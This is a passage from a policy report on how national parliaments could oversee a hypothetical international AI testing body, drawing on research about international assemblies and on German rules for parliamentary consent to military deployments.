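An AI body could have its own parliamentary assembly, with legislators from all its members. Governments have created many such assemblies since the 1990s, particularly in Africa, but seldom for specialised organisations. Rocabert and colleagues examined 73 international organisations. Of these, 31 were general-purpose organisations, which have open-ended aims and usually try to build a community among neighbouring countries, as the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) does. The other 42 were task-specific organisations, which work on defined problems. 22 of the general-purpose organisations (71%) had an assembly, compared with three of the task-specific ones (7%).

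Among organisations with similar members and powers, the general-purpose ones were still 27 percentage points more likely to have an assembly, with a margin of error from 15 to 39 points. This result was less certain in a model that also accounted for the number of members and the worldwide level of democracy. The authority of an organisation's secretariat made no clear difference. An AI body would therefore be unlikely to get an assembly just because it was powerful.

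The researchers attribute the pattern to what governments want from an assembly. An organisation that claims to unite several peoples looks more democratic if it has something like a parliament, whereas one with a narrow task can justify itself by involving experts or affected groups. In both cases, governments are reluctant to accept real limits on their own power. ECOWAS decided to create a parliament in 1993, when few of its members were democracies, while the Pacific Islands Forum, most of whose members are democracies, never created one.

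Most of the resulting assemblies are weak. Only the European Parliament and the East African Community's assembly share lawmaking power with governments. About a fifth of assemblies have a say in appointing their organisation's leaders, and member states have to consult only six before changing a treaty. But an assembly can gain power over time. The European Parliament began as the assembly of the European Coal and Steel Community, which governed two industries, though even then it could force the community's executive to resign.

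The study explains what governments have done, not necessarily what they should do. An AI body's priorities would affect health, work, security and civil rights, and that breadth could justify an assembly even if the body's technical task were narrow. Rocabert and colleagues considered whether broad policy scope explains where assemblies appear better than general purpose does. The two overlap heavily, but general purpose fitted the data better. So governments would probably need some persuading to give an assembly to a body that tests software. They could instead bring together members of existing parliaments, as Europol's scrutiny group does.

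The way legislators get their seats also affects whom they represent. Winzen and Rocabert studied all 38 assemblies that belonged to international organisations between 1945 and 2019 in *Citizen-centred or state-centred?*. They looked for direct elections, seats in proportion to population, and groups based on ideology instead of nationality. Half the assemblies had at least one of these features, but only the European Parliament and the parliament of MERCOSUR, a South American trade bloc, were strongly centred on citizens. The rest mostly represented states, as governments' delegates already do.

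If an AI assembly gave each country the same number of seats, a person in Iceland would have roughly 140 times as much representation as a person in Kenya. If it allocated seats strictly by population, Iceland might have none. Grouping members by ideology could help with either problem, because a Kenyan and an Icelander who both want more tests for discrimination could vote together more easily than they could in national delegations.

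Beat Habegger, a Swiss political scientist, compared the assemblies of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Winzen and Rocabert cite his argument that an assembly's ability to hold governments accountable depends on its powers over the organisation's lawmaking. The Council of Europe's assembly has the better tools. It elects the organisation's secretary general and the judges of the European Court of Human Rights, and governments ask for its opinion on draft treaties. The OSCE's assembly mainly adopts declarations, holds debates and helps observe elections.

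Even the stronger assembly had limited influence on AI. In April 2024, after governments had finished negotiating the Council of Europe's draft AI convention, the assembly gave its opinion and regretted that the text let each state choose how to deal with private companies. Governments adopted the convention a month later without removing that choice. An AI body's assembly would need an earlier role, or a power that governments could not ignore, such as electing the body's director.

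### Members without free elections

Some of the countries behind the September call don't hold free national elections. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the federal assembly is mainly advisory. The rulers appoint half of its 40 members and select the voters who elect the other half. If such an assembly had the same say in advance as the Danish parliament, the government would be represented twice, by its delegate and by legislators who depend on it.

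Suppose an AI assembly gives five seats to each of 20 countries, and three of the countries lack free elections. Their 15 members would hold 15% of the votes, enough to decide many close questions. The assembly could let those members speak but not vote. That would keep those governments from gaining extra votes through them, but it would leave residents of those three countries without a vote, even though a dangerous model could harm them as much as anyone else.

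Excluding undemocratic countries would be worse for a testing body than for a human rights organisation, because the body would need China's cooperation to test Chinese models. A practical compromise is to let every member state vote on the governing board but give extra weight to an assembly's approval only if its members won free elections. Residents and exiled groups could also send evidence directly to the secretariat. Neither measure would make up for the lack of free elections, but the secretariat might hear about dangers that a government preferred to ignore.

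### People outside the membership

People in countries that don't join the body can't vote for any of the members' governments, yet they may use the same models. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* reported in September that Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries must not merely receive standards they had little part in shaping. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, warned of dependence on technologies and rules designed elsewhere. In November, Pakistan's ambassador similarly called for all UN members and all parts of society to take part in developing important technologies, according to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026).

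AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's general debate in 2026, up from five in 2022. But the speakers represented governments. If Belize or Pakistan got a seat on the board, its minister would gain influence, but its parliament might gain none unless national rules required the minister to consult it.

Environmental law offers a way to involve people outside a country's borders. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border, such as a nuclear power station near the frontier, must notify the affected country. It must also give the public there the same opportunity to comment as its own public. An AI body could similarly publish its draft priorities in several languages, accept comments from anywhere and answer the main ones.

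The comparison is limited because a power station has identifiable neighbours, while an AI model can reach almost every country on the day of its release. The body could not notify and consult everyone in detail, but it could reserve part of its testing for risks to people in non-member countries. If it studied unsafe medical advice in two languages spoken mainly in those countries, it would need up to 770 prompts to reach the precision used earlier. The members would still choose the languages, so the people who speak them would have some protection but no authority over the choice.

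### Parliaments without specialists

A right to comment is of little use to legislators who can't judge what the body proposes. The US Congress has a research service with hundreds of staff, and Germany's Bundestag has had an office for assessing new technologies since 1990. Tuvalu's parliament has 16 members, including the ministers whom the others would have to question. If all three had the same six weeks to comment on a programme, their formal rights would be equal. But Congress, which already has the most influence, would probably send the most detailed comments and so give the body's staff the most to work with.

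The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of more than 180 national parliaments, has begun to address this problem. In October 2024 its members adopted a resolution on AI's impact on democracy, human rights and the rule of law, which encouraged parliaments to learn more about the technology. Two months later the IPU published guidelines for parliaments that want to use AI in their own work, such as transcribing debates or summarising documents. The guidelines cover topics such as privacy, security and staff training.

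Such training would help legislators understand what AI systems can do and how they fail, but it would not teach them to judge whether a test for loss of control measures anything real. The IPU's *World e-Parliament Report* (2024) also found that parliaments in richer countries tend to have more advanced digital systems. Those systems are only a rough guide to a parliament's ability to oversee an AI body, since a parliament can have excellent software and nobody who understands evaluations. But a parliament that can't afford reliable computer systems is unlikely to hire specialists in testing frontier models.

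It would be cheaper for parliaments to share specialists. If each of 20 parliaments hired two, they would need 40 people from a small field in which developers pay very well. A joint office of eight could read the draft programme, estimate what each option would leave untested, and answer questions from any member parliament. Each parliament would pay for less than half a salary. As in Gailmard's model of shared audits, some would be tempted to let the others pay, so contributions should be compulsory.

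A joint office would also make all 20 parliaments depend on the same eight specialists. If the specialists underestimated a danger, every parliament might make the same mistake, whereas separate advisers might have disagreed. The office could reduce this risk by publishing dissenting opinions and letting parliaments seek outside advice. It should also answer requests in the order they arrive, or guarantee smaller parliaments a share of its time, so that the largest parliaments don't take up most of it.

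The IPU could host such an office, but the US Congress left the organisation in the late 1990s. Although Congress needs the help less than most legislatures do, its absence would leave the office with no formal link to the legislators with the most power over American developers. Parliaments elsewhere would have to find another way to compare their questions with those of Congress.

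## Dividing decisions between prior approval and later review

Even with shared specialists, 30 parliaments could not approve every decision of an AI testing body in time, and many of those decisions don't need their approval. The hypothetical design below separates decisions that legislators should influence in advance from those they can review later. The body has 30 member states and, as in the earlier examples, ten testers who provide 120 tester-months a year. Its governing board needs 20 votes to adopt a programme. Each member parliament sends two legislators to a joint committee, including one from the opposition if there is one.

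### Three tests for a decision

Approval in advance matters most when nobody can reverse the decision. The staff can replace a test method that turns out to be poor and run the test again. But if a threshold set too high lets a developer publish a dangerous model's weights, a later review cannot undo the release, as in the numerical model.

Prior approval also requires someone to foresee the decision. The board knows that it must divide its budget every year, but it can't predict when a model will show a new dangerous ability. For events like that, legislators can only settle beforehand who may act, within what limits and for how long.

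The remaining test is whether the choice is mainly one of values or of technique, which is the central-bank distinction between aims and means.

| Decision | Can anyone reverse it? | Can anyone foresee it? | Values or technique? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a risk area | Yes, the next year | Usually | Mostly values | Legislators comment, then the board votes |
| Dividing the budget | Mostly, the next year | Yes | Values | Legislators give guidance before the draft |
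| Choosing test methods | Yes, by testing again | Partly | Technique | Staff decide and publish reasons; review later |
| Setting a capability threshold | Not if a dangerous model gets through | Yes | Both | Prior approval to raise it; later confirmation to lower it |
| Responding to an urgent finding | Often not | No | Both | Director acts, gives notice and seeks confirmation |
| Publishing results | No | The type of result, yes | Both | Legislators approve rules; staff apply them; review later |

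Raising a threshold and lowering one need different rules. Raising it lets more capable models through without extra checks, so a mistake may be permanent. A delegate could therefore vote for an increase only after their own parliament had had 60 days to object. Lowering a threshold mainly delays products, so the director could do it at once. Under the same rule as in the draft AI treaty, the change would lapse after 30 days unless the board confirmed it. The deadline has to be short because a developer can't recover a lost month of sales, and a small company might not survive one.

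Decisions about what to publish are hard to reverse. Nobody can withdraw instructions for getting past a safeguard once they are online, and a warning published after an attack doesn't help the victims. The staff can't wait for 30 parliaments to approve each publication, but legislators can approve in advance which categories of information the body always publishes, which it holds back until a developer repairs a flaw, and which it sends only to restricted committees.

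### Consent to sending troops abroad

Some parliaments already combine prior approval with an emergency exception when governments send soldiers on missions for the UN, NATO or the EU. *The Use of Force under International Auspices* (Born and Hänggi, 2005) compared 16 EU or NATO members. The Czech, Danish, Dutch, German, Hungarian, Italian, Norwegian and Swedish parliaments had the power to approve or reject such missions in advance, while the other eight, including those of Britain, France and the United States, did not.

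Born and Hänggi consider prior approval by far the strongest power a parliament has over missions abroad. Once troops have left, bringing them home can endanger the mission and damage the country's reputation. Control over money is a poor substitute for the same reason. Some rules have changed since 2005. France amended its constitution in 2008 to require the government to inform parliament within three days of starting an operation and to get its consent to continue beyond four months.

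Germany's *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 2005) requires the government to get consent from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends armed forces abroad. The government's request must state the mission's task, area, legal basis, duration and cost, and the maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but can't amend it, and it can later withdraw its consent. Planning and preparation don't require consent.

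If danger is imminent, the German government may send troops before asking the Bundestag for consent, but it must then ask without delay. If the Bundestag refuses, the mission has to end.

Germany used this exception to evacuate people from Kabul in 2021. A crisis team decided on the mission on 15 August and the first troops left the next day, according to the government's request to the German Bundestag (2021). The German Federal Government (2021) explained in *Cabinet approves evacuation mission* that the Taliban's rapid advance required swift action. On 25 August the Bundestag approved the mission by 539 votes to 9, with 90 abstentions. The government stopped the flights a day later, as Schober (2021) noted in *Simulierte Hilfe*.

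The Bundestag therefore consented when the mission was almost over. Its real control over the evacuation came from a law it had passed 16 years earlier, which defined when the government could act alone.

Some missions end before parliament can vote on them. In February 2011 German soldiers evacuated German citizens from Libya, and the government never asked for parliament's consent. The Greens, then in opposition, challenged this in court. The Federal Constitutional Court's *On the scope of the requirement of parliamentary approval for deployments* (2015) held that the government didn't need a vote on a finished mission, because parliament could no longer influence it. But the government must promptly give the whole Bundestag a full account, normally in writing. The court also ruled that parliament's refusal to approve a mission ends it but doesn't make the government's earlier decision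 illegal. Judges can fully review whether the danger was imminent, based on what the government knew at the time.

These rules suit urgent AI tests quite well:

- Staff could prepare without approval, for instance by writing questions or arranging access to a model.
- The director could use the reserve at once, with written notice to the board and the restricted committees within 72 hours.
- To take other testers off planned work for more than 30 days, the director would need the board's consent. The reserve alone could work for ten weeks before a vote.
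- If the board refused, the work would stop, but nobody would be punished for having started it in good faith.
- After a check that ended before any vote, the director would owe legislators a written account.
- An independent reviewer would examine each emergency and judge it on what the staff knew when they acted.

Without good-faith protection, testers who feared punishment for a false alarm might wait for more evidence. The outside reviewer is meant to stop a director from calling everything urgent to get around the programme. The Libyan case suggests that the reviewer also needs a deadline, since the court ruled four and a half years after the evacuation.

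Unlike a troop deployment, an AI test cannot be stopped by one national parliament. German soldiers come home if the German parliament refuses to approve their deployment, but the board could continue an AI test over that parliament's objection with the votes of 20 other members. Confirmation therefore has to come from the board, and each parliament influences only its own delegate.

### A two-year calendar

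The invented body keeps two of its ten testers, or 24 tester-months a year, in reserve, which leaves 96. If legislators ask for at least three models to be tested for each of the four risks, those tests take 81 tester-months. The remaining 15 are enough for three more cyberattack tests, or for one more cyberattack test and one more biological misuse test.

| Date | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
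| 1 March 2028 | Guidance on minimum coverage, shares of effort and populations | Parliaments, through the joint committee |
| 31 March 2028 | Three possible programmes, with the testing time for each | Secretariat |
| 31 May 2028 | Comments close | Legislators and the public |
| 30 June 2028 | Draft programme, with a reasoned reply to each comment | Board and secretariat |
| September–October 2028 | Questions to ministers and instructions to delegates | National parliaments |
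| 15 November 2028 | Vote on the programme | Board |
| 1 January 2029 | Testing begins and the reserve becomes available | Director |
| 15 July 2029 | Half-year count of planned and completed tests | Secretariat |
| 15 January 2030 | Annual report; hearings follow until 15 February | Secretariat, then legislators |
| 28 February 2030 | Votes on corrections and other consequences | Board |

Comments would close 168 days before the board's vote. At Europol, legislators discussed the 2026–2028 draft only 36 days before the board voted. Unlike Europol's scrutiny group, the joint committee wouldn't need consensus. It would publish each recommendation with the number of delegations that supported it, and the secretariat would have to answer any recommendation supported by at least ten delegations.

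Governments would have to send drafts to their parliaments on the day they received them. German law already imposes a similar duty for EU matters. The Federal Constitutional Court found that the government had breached this duty by not sending the Bundestag the draft plan for an EU naval operation in the Mediterranean early enough (*Federal Government should have notified Parliament as early as possible*, 2022).

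A new cycle would start every March, so two would always overlap. As a result, the report on 2029 would appear in January 2030, two months after the board had adopted the 2030 programme and too late to shape it. The half-year count in July would come four months before the board's vote, so legislators could still use it to change the next year's tests.

The February votes would be automatic. If the body had missed a minimum without a reason the board accepted, the board would have to vote on moving testers to that risk for the remaining ten months of 2030. After two such years in a row, it would also have to vote on whether to keep the director. A majority could still decide to do nothing, but it would have to do so on the record.

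German military deployments show how an expiry date can regularly bring a decision back to the legislature. In November 2026 the Bundestag extended a naval surveillance mission in the Mediterranean by a year and accepted a cut in the troop limit from 550 to 440, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Kampf gegen Waffenschmuggel* (2026). The Bundestag can't amend a request, so the government must have proposed the lower limit. A similar one-year limit on each risk's minimum would make the board justify that minimum again.

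### Three cases

Two other designs are useful for comparison. In a review-only design, the board and director make all the decisions, and legislators read the annual report and hold hearings. In a full prior approval design, delegates from at least 20 countries must get their parliaments' consent before the body adopts a programme, changes a test or responds to an emergency.

**A sudden dangerous capability.** On 12 March 2029 testers notice that a model seems able to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. The developer plans to publish its weights on 26 March. A quick check would take 3 tester-months, which is six weeks for the two reserve testers, or about 11 days if six colleagues join them from other work.

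Under the combined design, they start at once and finish on 23 March. The director, who has already notified the board, then convenes the member governments three days before the release. The body has no power to stop the developer, so the outcome depends on whether the government with authority over the company acts in those three days.

Full prior approval does worst here. In August 2021, the Bundestag voted ten days after the crisis team's decision. Even if 20 parliaments all moved that quickly, testing would start on 22 March and end on 2 April, a week after the release. With only later review, the director can start immediately but has no rule for when to interrupt other tests or whom to warn. A cautious director might hesitate, and legislators would not learn about it until the following January.

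Testing for loss of control is difficult, so the staff could keep postponing it for a long time. Each delay would have a plausible reason, and nobody outside the body would notice the neglect.

Relying only on later review gives the worst result in this case. The January 2030 report shows that the body ran no loss-of-control tests in 2029, but the board has already adopted the 2030 programme. If the board refuses to reopen the programme, testing starts in 2031, after 24 models have reached the public without a test for this risk. The committee also has no agreed minimum against which to judge the omission.

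In the combined design, the July count shows that the staff have completed none of the three required tests. Those tests need 24 tester-months, half the working time the eight programme testers have left in 2029, so the body can still finish its whole programme. About six models would have come out in the meantime.

Full prior approval could also prevent the neglect if 20 parliaments agreed on a minimum. If they couldn't agree and the previous year's programme continued, so would the neglect. Neither design that involves legislators beforehand helps with a risk none of them has thought of, so the testers should be able to propose a new risk area and use the reserve for a small pilot before the board votes on it.

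In one hypothetical case, a member pays 40% of the AI body's budget and is home to a leading developer whose models do badly on loss-of-control tests. In April 2029, the member's officials privately tell the body's director that next year's payment is in doubt unless the body runs fewer of these tests.

Review alone is again the weakest design, because the director can comply with the funder without asking anyone and later blame the missing tests on problems with access. Under full prior approval, the director would need the consent of 20 parliaments to change the programme, so complying quietly would be almost impossible. The combined design protects the minimum of three tests, but the director could still please the funder by choosing easier ones. It is therefore weaker than full prior approval on this point, and it relies on outside evaluators to repeat some of the tests.

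Parliaments can give way to pressure too. Hungary used to require a two-thirds majority in parliament to send troops abroad. Born and Hänggi report that after pressure from NATO, Hungary moved the decision to the government in 2003 for operations that NATO agreed by consensus.

If the funder openly carries out its threat, the effect depends on how much money the body loses. Without 40% of its money, it would have 72 tester-months, fewer than the 81 that the minimum requires. If no member could pay more than 25%, the loss of one would leave at least 90. The highest limit that protects the minimum is 32.5%. A limit also means turning down money that could have paid for more tests, unless smaller members raise their contributions.

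| Case | Review only | Combined design | Full prior approval | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden capability | Quick check possible, but no duty to warn | Governments warned three days before release | Check ends a week after release | Full prior approval |
| Neglected risk | Up to 24 models before correction | About six models before correction | Works if 20 parliaments agree | Review only |
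| Funder's pressure | Director can comply unnoticed | Minimum safe, quality of tests less so | Change needs parliaments' consent | Review only |

The combined design is never the worst, but the cases favour it because they are the problems it was built to handle. It would do badly if a director misused emergencies just below the 30-day limit, or if most of the board wanted to neglect the same risk.

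### Delay

Critics of the German system say parliamentary consent is too slow. In 2026 Germany offered to help clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz once the war between the United States, Israel and Iran was over. *Wenn Minensucher den Bundestag benötigen*, an opinion piece in *Cicero*, called the need for a Bundestag vote a form of military paralysis and argued that a small mission to protect a trade route shouldn't be treated the same way as combat.

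The vote doesn't seem to have delayed this mission. Preparation needs no consent, so the government could move a minehunter and a supply ship to the eastern Mediterranean, seven to ten days from the strait, as taz's *Bundeswehr in der Straße von Hormus* explained. The ships later sailed on to Djibouti. The Bundestag had not refused anything by July, when the defence ministry pulled them back because fighting had resumed, according to Defense News' *With no Iran war end in sight* (2026).

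One mission can't show that consent never causes harmful delay. Allies may also hesitate to rely on a country whose parliament might say no. The German Bundestag's *Final Report by the Commission* (2015) responded to this concern by proposing yearly reports on the forces that allies depend on, so that legislators would know about these commitments before a crisis.

Deadlines can limit the delay. A German law on aid to euro-area countries (German Bundestag, 2012, English version) requires the Bundestag to vote within a reasonable time and take account of the euro area's own deadlines. Under the AI body's calendar, if a parliament hasn't instructed its delegate by 31 October, the delegate is free to vote on the programme.

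### Politicisation

Born and Hänggi point out that votes on military deployments also test whether a government still has its majority, so party discipline can decide them. In Hungary, where the government needed opposition votes to reach two thirds, domestic disputes sometimes swayed the result. The same could happen in parliamentary votes on an AI body's programme, for example if a party supported tests only in return for votes on an unrelated tax law.

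The guidance is meant to bring in some politics, but the design tries to keep politics out of individual results. Legislators give their guidance ten months before testing starts. They don't choose the models or the tests, and they can't change a finding. A legislator who knows that a local developer is weak on one risk can still argue for fewer tests of that risk.

Hungary's higher threshold for approval gave the opposition influence, but also something to bargain with. Giving each parliament two seats on a committee that can only advise would let the opposition express its views without being able to block decisions.

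### Overload

Under full prior approval, a parliament would have to consider each of the 15 or so tests in the yearly programme and every later change. Under the combined design, a national committee would have five tasks a year: guidance, comments, instructions, a look at the half-year count and a hearing on the report. It would also have to deal with any emergencies.

A parliament can also divide the work internally. For the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, a German law reserves some decisions for the full Bundestag and leaves others to its Budget Committee (German Bundestag, 2012). The government needs the committee's advance approval for some of these. For an AI body, the full parliament could vote on joining, on leaving and on raising thresholds. A committee could handle the yearly programme, and a few members with security clearance could receive urgent notices.

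Five tasks may still be too many for some committees. In Born and Hänggi's survey, the Norwegian parliament's defence committee had one staff member and the US Senate's had 50. The joint office of specialists would help with the technical reading, but someone in each parliament has to decide what that country wants.

Letting routine matters pass without a debate could save time, but the Bundestag made little use of this option in the decade after it was introduced. Under the 2005 law, a small deployment counts as approved unless a parliamentary group or 5% of members asks for a debate within seven days. When the commission reported in 2015, the Bundestag had approved nothing this way since 2006. One reason was that silence counted as agreement, so a group that opposed a mission had to demand a debate to register its opposition. The commission suggested letting a group accept the short procedure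 while recording that it didn't support the mission. The AI body's joint committee could handle minor programme changes, such as moving one test from spring to autumn, in the same way and publish the names of the delegations that objected.
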